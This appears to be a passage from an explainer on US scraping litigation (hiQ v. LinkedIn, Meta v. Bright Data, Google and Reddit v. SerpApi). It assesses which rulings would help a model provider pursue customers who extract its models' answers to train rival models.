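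The Ninth Circuit found only that hiQ was likely to win on this point. *hiQ's Groundbreaking Injunction Against LinkedIn Reaffirmed*, by Farella Braun + Martel, warns that scraping behind a password could still break the law. The firm represented hiQ, so it had no reason to understate the victory.

hiQ did much worse on contract law. The district court lifted its order later in 2022 because hiQ was no longer a going concern, as Eric Goldman's blog's *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022) reports. On 4 November, the court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. Proskauer's *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* explains that the breaches included hiQ's own scraping and its use of contractors who logged in to check data.

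LinkedIn won its claim over the contractors' fake profiles without a trial. But Privacy World's *Federal Court Rules in Favor of LinkedIn's Breach of Contract Claim* (2022) notes that LinkedIn's own conduct left factual questions about the scraping open. LinkedIn and hiQ then settled, according to Wikipedia's *HiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, so the court never made a final ruling on the CFAA.

The same judge, Edward Chen, later decided Meta's case against the proxy company Bright Data, which had collected and resold public information from Facebook and Instagram. Lowenstein Sandler's *Meta v. Bright Data Ruling Has Important Implications for Webscraping Activities* explains that Bright Data also had accounts on both services and had accepted their terms when it opened those accounts.

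In January 2024, Chen ruled for Bright Data on Meta's contract claim. He concluded that Meta's terms didn't prohibit scraping public data "while logged off" (MediaPost, *Judge Sides Against Meta In Battle Over Scraping Public Data*). The court had found no proof that Bright Data collected anything while logged in. Bright Data used its accounts for marketing, according to Dubois in *Judge Sides with Bright Data in the Case against Meta*. Meta dropped the rest of the case the following month.

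### Google and Reddit: getting past a bot detector

Google has tried copyright law instead. SerpApi, a Texas company, sells data it scrapes from Google's search results. Google sued it in December 2025 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around technology that controls access to copyrighted works. The technology in this case was SearchGuard, which sends unfamiliar visitors a script to run and blocks those that fail. Google alleged that SerpApi disguised automated searches as human ones and shared the authorisation from one solved challenge with other browsers.

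On 20 July 2026, the judge dismissed both of Google's claims. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) explains that many search results contain no copyrighted material, so the DMCA doesn't protect them. Other results contain licensed images, but Google hadn't shown that the images' owners had authorised SearchGuard. But the judge accepted that Google was entitled to sue and had adequately alleged circumvention.

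In August, Google amended its complaint to add contract terms, including one that requires reasonable efforts to protect a partner's content (Search Engine Journal, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). The judge dismissed the complaint again in November, this time because Google hadn't alleged enough about the creativity of the content (Weld, 2026, *Google Falls Short In Renewed SerpApi Scraping Suit*). She gave Google until 30 November to try again. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) notes that she hasn't ruled that the scraping is lawful.

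A different court was more receptive when Reddit sued SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity over the same system. Reddit licenses its users' posts to Google and alleged that specific contract terms required Google to protect them. The court let most of the DMCA claims proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). It rejected the argument that SearchGuard can't control access if people can still read the pages, and compared SearchGuard to a door that opens only when it recognises a resident's face. This early ruling decided only whether Reddit had alleged enough, so Reddit still has to prove its claims.

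### Which points apply to a model provider's customers?

A model API has no public pages, and customers accept the provider's terms when they open an account. These facts change how each case applies, but the applications in the table are inferences that no court made in these rulings.

| Ruling | Did it depend on public pages? | Likely effect at a model API |
|---|---|---|
| Scraping LinkedIn's public profiles probably didn't violate the CFAA | Yes | Little help to an extractor, since access requires a key |
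| hiQ's contractors breached LinkedIn's terms with fake profiles | No | Helps a provider sue over accounts with false identities |
| Meta's terms didn't cover logged-off scraping | Yes | Little help to an account holder, but perhaps some to a lab that only buys transcripts |
| Google hadn't shown that SearchGuard protected copyrighted works with their owners' authority | No | Makes a DMCA claim difficult |

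Contract law therefore looks like a provider's best option, but the hiQ case suggests that if a provider knowingly lets a campaign continue while it gathers evidence or serves decoys, the operator may argue that the provider failed to enforce its own terms. A contract claim is also harder to bring against a lab that never opened an account and only bought answers from a relay.

The CFAA probably applies more clearly to stolen keys than to valid accounts. The hiQ opinion, quoted on Frederic Borel's blog (2022), describes an earlier case in which a former employee acted without authorisation by using current employees' logins. But *Van Buren* held that someone entitled to obtain information doesn't violate the CFAA merely by having an improper motive. A paying customer who trains a rival model on the answers might use that holding as a defence.

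The DMCA claim would face the same difficulty as Google's, because US copyright law generally requires a human author and a model generates the answers. Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment also failed, because the court held that copyright law already governed the copying.

A lawsuit could still reveal whether a defendant trained a model on the answers, which no detector can do, because a court can order the defendant to hand over its records. In hiQ's case, the judge partly granted LinkedIn's request for sanctions over lost or destroyed evidence. But a provider first has to find a defendant that the court can reach. The labs named in the 2026 disclosures are in China, and many of the accounts were in false names.
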